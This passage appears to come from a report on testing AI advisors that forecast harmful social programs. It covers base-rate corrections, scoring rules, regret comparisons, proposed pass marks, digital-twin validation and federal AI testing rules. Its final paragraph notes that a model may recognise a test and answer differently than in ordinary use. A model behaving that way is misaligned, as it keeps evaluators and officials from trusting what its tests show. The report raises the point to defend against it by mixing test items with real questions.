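About 3.4% of the effects in the crime prevention reviews were significantly harmful. At that rate, evaluators need about 1,470 effects to find 50 harmful ones. If the advisor warns about 40 of those 50, its sensitivity (the share of harmful effects it catches) is 80%, but with so few cases the margin of error is 11 points either way.

Even this assumes that the 50 results are independent. If they come from ten studies with five results each, a model that gets one result wrong will probably get others from the same study wrong too. With a correlation of 0.5 within studies, the 50 results provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the margin grows to 19 points.

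False alarms are a bigger problem. Specificity is the share of other results for which the advisor gives no warning. A specificity of 90% sounds good, but it means 142 false alarms among the 1,420 effects that were not significantly harmful. Only 22% of the warnings would be right. The table compares this with an enriched test set in which half of the results are harmful:

| | Natural mix | Enriched set |
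|---|---|---|
| Harmful results | 50 | 50 |
| Other results | 1,420 | 50 |
| Correct warnings | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 142 | 5 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 22% | 89% |

The advisor is equally good in both columns. Enrichment saves evaluators from collecting 1,470 effects, but the 89% is an artifact of the enriched mix and would badly mislead an official.

To correct it, evaluators take the sensitivity and specificity from the enriched set and apply them to the real base rate. Correct warnings cover 0.034 × 0.8, or 2.7%, of all programs, and false alarms cover 0.966 × 0.1, or 9.7%. The share of warnings that are right is 2.7 / (2.7 + 9.7), or 22% again. An official in a field with a different base rate can use that rate instead. For boot camps, where 16% of results were harmful, about 60% of warnings would be right.

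A small error in specificity can greatly change the corrected share of warnings that are right. With only 50 non-harmful results, an estimated specificity of 90% is accurate to within about 8 points, so the corrected share could be as low as 13% or as high as 62%. With 1,000, it would be between 19% and 26%. Evaluators should therefore use every harmful result they can find and add many non-harmful ones, which are much easier to collect.

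The mix of null and beneficial results in the test set also matters, because an advisor will probably give more false alarms for programs with no effect than for programs that work. Suppose its specificity is 85% on null results and 98% on benefits. Null results outnumbered benefits by about five to three in the crime prevention reviews, and at that ratio its overall specificity would be about 90%. A test set of mostly successful programs would make the advisor look better than that.

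Evaluators also need to correct for the enriched set when they score stated probabilities. On that set, an advisor that gives every program a 3.4% chance of harm seems far too optimistic, although it is right on average about the programs officials see. Evaluators can fix this by weighting the results to match the natural mix, counting each result that isn't harmful about 28 times as much as a harmful one. They should also not tell the advisor what proportion of the results are harmful, because it might adjust its answers to fit.

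### When a false alarm is not false

So far, this report has called a program harmful if a trial found statistically significant harm, but most trials are too small to detect the harm. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 programs, 309 do harm, but only 50 of those have trials that report significant harm. A perfect advisor would warn about all 309. An evaluator who trusted the trials would count the other 259 warnings as false alarms and conclude that only 16% of the warnings were right.

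Comparing averages avoids this problem, because chance errors in individual trials largely cancel out. It can show whether the warnings are informative overall, though not which ones were right. The programs that the perfect advisor warned about would have an average result of about −0.06 SD, and the rest would average +0.10. Thirty trials of programs with warnings would estimate their average to within about 0.03 SD, which is enough to show that it was negative. For the less perfect forecaster described earlier, whose squared error was half that of always predicting the average, programs with a negative forecast would average −0.04 SD, so thirty trials would be only just enough.

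### Scoring rules

The Brier score measures the accuracy of an advisor's probabilities. For each program, the evaluator takes the stated chance of significant harm, subtracts 1 if the trial found such harm and 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

An advisor that always gave the base rate of 3.4% would have a Brier score of 0.033. An advisor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would score 0.028, or 15% better, if it gave a 22% chance of harm with each warning and 0.8% otherwise. If the same advisor said that every program it warned about would certainly do harm and that the rest certainly would not, it would score 0.103, about three times as bad as the base rate. The Brier score therefore penalizes the kind of certainty that Manski criticizes, even when the advisor has skill.

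For numerical forecasts, evaluators can check how often results fall inside the advisor's 80% intervals, counting misses above and below separately. With 250 independent results, this measured coverage is accurate to within 5 percentage points. The interval score also penalizes intervals that are too wide. For an 80% interval, it equals the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. An interval from −0.06 to 0.14 SD scores 0.20 if it contains the result and 0.60 if the result is −0.10.

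Neither score shows whether following the advisor leads to better decisions. For that, evaluators can compare the regret from following the advisor with the regret from a simple rule. Suppose every program either gains $4 million or loses $8 million, as in the earlier example, and a pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the total regret for 1,000 programs, in millions of dollars, would be:

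| Rule | 3.4% of programs do harm | 30% do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt every program | 272 | 2,400 |
| Reject programs with a warning | 441 | 760 |
| Pilot programs with a warning, adopt the rest | 175 | 920 |

When harm is rare, rejecting every program the advisor warns about is worse than ignoring the advisor, because it avoids about 27 harmful programs but also rejects 97 good ones. Using the warnings to decide which programs to pilot reduces regret by $97 million, so it is worthwhile if each of the 124 pilots costs less than about $780,000, including the cost of delay.

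When 30% of programs do harm, 77% of the advisor's warnings are right, and it is better to reject a program that gets a warning than to pilot it. Even after a good pilot result, the program would have a 46% chance of doing harm, and adoption is worthwhile only if that chance is below one in three. The best way to use the same advisor can therefore differ between fields, depending on how common harmful programs are.

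### Proposed pass marks

The pass marks below are proposals, not an established standard. Each test the advisor passes would allow a government to use it for one more purpose, so the government could benefit before the last test is done.

| Test | Proposed pass mark | What a pass would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Trials reported after the cutoff | Squared error at least 25% below the better simple rule; 75–85% of results inside the 80% intervals | Rough forecasts that an analyst checks |
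| Enriched set | Sensitivity above 60% even at the low end of its range; specificity of at least 90% after reweighting | Warnings that lead officials to consider a pilot |
| Registered forecasts | The same marks for error and coverage; a Brier score at least 10% better than the base rate | Probabilities of harm in official briefings |
| Silent running | Errors no larger than the human advisors'; less regret than the simple rule | Recommendations on which programs to pilot |
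| Randomized pilot | A chance of harm below a level that officials set beforehand | Adoption of that program |
| Randomized advice | Officials approve fewer harmful proposals and at most 5 points fewer useful ones | Routine use, with continued checks |

In Vivalt's study, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 39% below the better rule's and GPT-5.1's was 14% below, so only GPT-6 Astra would meet the 25% mark. A stricter mark would be hard to justify with so few papers. The sensitivity mark is deliberately modest, because an advisor that catches 60% of harmful programs is still useful if officials know it misses the rest.

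An advisor's overall accuracy score can hide poor forecasts for particular groups. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (2024), a paper on medical evidence, proposes a check that tolerates negligible errors but looks for serious ones within subgroups. It calculates a lower bound on the largest subgroup error and compares that with a critical value, such as the smallest error that would account for the whole estimated effect. If an advisor predicts a gain of 0.08 SD for children with disabilities, but past trials show that its forecasts for such children are at least 0.08 SD too high, an official should disregard the prediction, even if the advisor is accurate on average.

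Li and Ji also recommend reporting results separately for each kind of outcome and intervention. If no trial of the program exists, they suggest checking forecasts against similar experiments or a small pilot. If neither is available, evaluators can alter the program's description and see whether the forecast changes sensibly. A model that fails this check is unreliable, but Li and Ji point out that passing it does not establish that the forecasts are accurate.

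### "Digital twins" checked against 37 trials

*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of predictions with trials of a social program, in this case job training. It used anonymized tax records to predict what people in training programs would have earned without the training. The estimated effect is their actual earnings minus that prediction.

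Chetty and colleagues' twins are statistical predictions from real people's work histories. They don't answer questions and have little in common with the twins Gupta described, which are language models that imitate individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a test of the language-model kind in 19 pre-registered studies with 164 outcomes, conducted partly because earlier tests may have overlapped with the models' training data.

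The researchers had records on 105,216 participants and tax data on 327 million adults from 1999 to 2025. They trained a machine learning model on nonparticipants to predict later earnings from earlier work, industry, demographics and neighborhood. A second model estimated how likely each person was to enroll. They combined the two models to adjust for differences between participants and nonparticipants.

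They then compared their estimates with 37 randomized trials of 24 programs, conducted between 2000 and 2019. Their typical error was about the same size as the trials', and 60% smaller than that of the simpler statistical models in earlier research. A method without random assignment can do this well because chance affects the trials' results too, but has little effect on estimates from such large tax data. The remaining errors come mainly from differences the records don't show, such as motivation.

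Social Finance, a nonprofit that works with the method, says the method's estimates are as reliable as those from randomized trials. The 37 comparisons support this claim about the typical error in programs like these, but they don't show that it holds for every program. Chetty also leads an organization that uses the method to invest in training programs, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the test.

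The most useful idea for validating an AI advisor comes from Chetty and colleagues, who used trials to estimate how the bias of studies without random assignment varies from program to program. This let them say how uncertain their estimate was for a program that had never had a trial. Researchers had already measured such bias as the gap between a study's estimate and a trial's, as *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) does in standard deviations. Much of the earlier work on job training asked whether a method without random assignment was free of bias, whereas Chetty and colleagues assumed that it might not be.

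Evaluators could use past trials to correct an AI advisor's forecasts and estimate the remaining error. Suppose its forecasts average 0.02 SD higher than the trial results, and the gaps have a spread of 0.10 SD. If the trials have a standard error of 0.08 SD, chance explains part of that spread, which leaves √(0.10² − 0.08²), or 0.06 SD, for the advisor's own errors. When it forecasts a gain of 0.08 SD for a new program, the corrected forecast is 0.06 SD, give or take 0.06 SD. The chance that the program does harm is then about 16%, whatever probability the advisor gave. This method works only if the new program resembles the ones in the trials.

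The tax method could provide many more results for testing an advisor, but it can't replace a forecast because it needs the later earnings of people who have already taken part. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programs in the United States have had a randomized trial. If tax records gave good estimates for even a third of the rest, evaluators would have more than the 1,470 effects calculated above, at least for earnings. They would have to allow for bias in each estimate before concluding that a program did harm.

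The study also found that the same program can have very different effects in different places and years, so an advisor that passes a test on one site's results may still be wrong about another site.

### Official rules on testing

American federal agencies already have to test some AI systems before using them, under a 2025 memorandum (M-25-21) from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The requirement applies to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Human oversight doesn't automatically exempt a use.

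The White House's AI guidelines for federal agencies cover areas that include access to education, housing, employment and other programs, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies (2025). Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its effects, and keep monitoring it for adverse effects. The tests before deployment must simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to the legal site Mondaq. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that agencies had 365 days to document compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers. If a system does not comply, the agency must stop using it.

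It is unclear whether these rules would cover an AI policy advisor. OMB notes that AI can be part of a high-impact decision without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. A department could argue that the minister's judgment was the basis and the AI's forecast was only background. There is a loose precedent in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency considers AI that helps evaluate job applicants likely to fall outside the stricter category.

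Limited pilots of an AI system are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, the people affected can opt out. The exemption is reasonable for silent running, in which nobody acts on the output, but it would be harder to defend for a pilot in which the advisor's recommendations determined who got a program.

OMB also encourages agencies that buy AI to test it in real-world conditions and to make sure that developers have not trained it on the test data. The same advice applies to the enriched set of harmful programs, which would be worthless as a test once a developer had trained on it. But monitoring an AI system for its own adverse effects doesn't test whether it can foresee those of a social program. An agency that relies on a policy advisor should run the harm test whichever category the advisor falls into.

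### Late results, new models and changing programs

One objection to all this testing is that by the time the results arrive, the model or the program will have changed. It is a serious objection to some of the tests and hardly affects others:

| Test | If results take years | If the model changes | If the program changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials reported after the cutoff | Still works | Needs newer results | Less relevant |
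| Enriched set | Still works | Needs newer results | Less relevant |
| Registered forecasts | Slow | Starts again | Less relevant |
| Silent running | Slow | Starts again for the AI; human forecasts remain useful | Still works for current proposals |
| Randomized pilot | Shows early effects only | Still works | Needs repeating after a major change |
| Randomized advice | Works with finished trials | Partly carries over | Less relevant |

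Delay matters most for effects that appear late, such as the lower test scores in Tennessee or the higher adult earnings of children who moved when young in Moving to Opportunity. Evaluators can avoid a ten-year wait by using old trials whose long-term results are about to come out. If a preschool trial began in 2016 and its ten-year results appear after the model's training cutoff, the advisor can forecast them from the program's description and the early results. This tests whether it can foresee that a gain will fade or reverse, though not whether it could have done so before the program began.

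New models are a harder problem for registered forecasts, because a good record applies only to the version that made the forecasts. Even changing a model's settings can matter. When Vivalt gave Claude Opus 4.8 less reasoning effort and a lower output limit, its squared error rose by 9% on the most recent papers. A department that tests a model at high reasoning effort and then uses it at low effort therefore hasn't tested the advisor it relies on.

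Repeating the cutoff test for each new version takes little effort, but a later cutoff leaves fewer results to test against, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in Vivalt's study. A department can keep using the older version until the new one has passed. It can also ask both versions the same new questions, which shows fairly quickly whether the newer one is worse. A pilot's results remain valid whichever model recommended the program, so a pilot is the best protection when models change quickly.

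Programs can also change when a new organization adopts them. A charity might tutor children in small groups led by volunteers, while a city adopting the program hires staff and doubles the group size. An advisor that forecast the charity's trial accurately may still be wrong about the city's version. A local pilot tests the version the city will run, as long as the city doesn't change the program again when expanding it.

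A model may also notice that it is being tested and answer differently than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators should therefore mix test questions with real ones and give more weight to silent running and to the pilot's results, which don't depend on the model's behavior.
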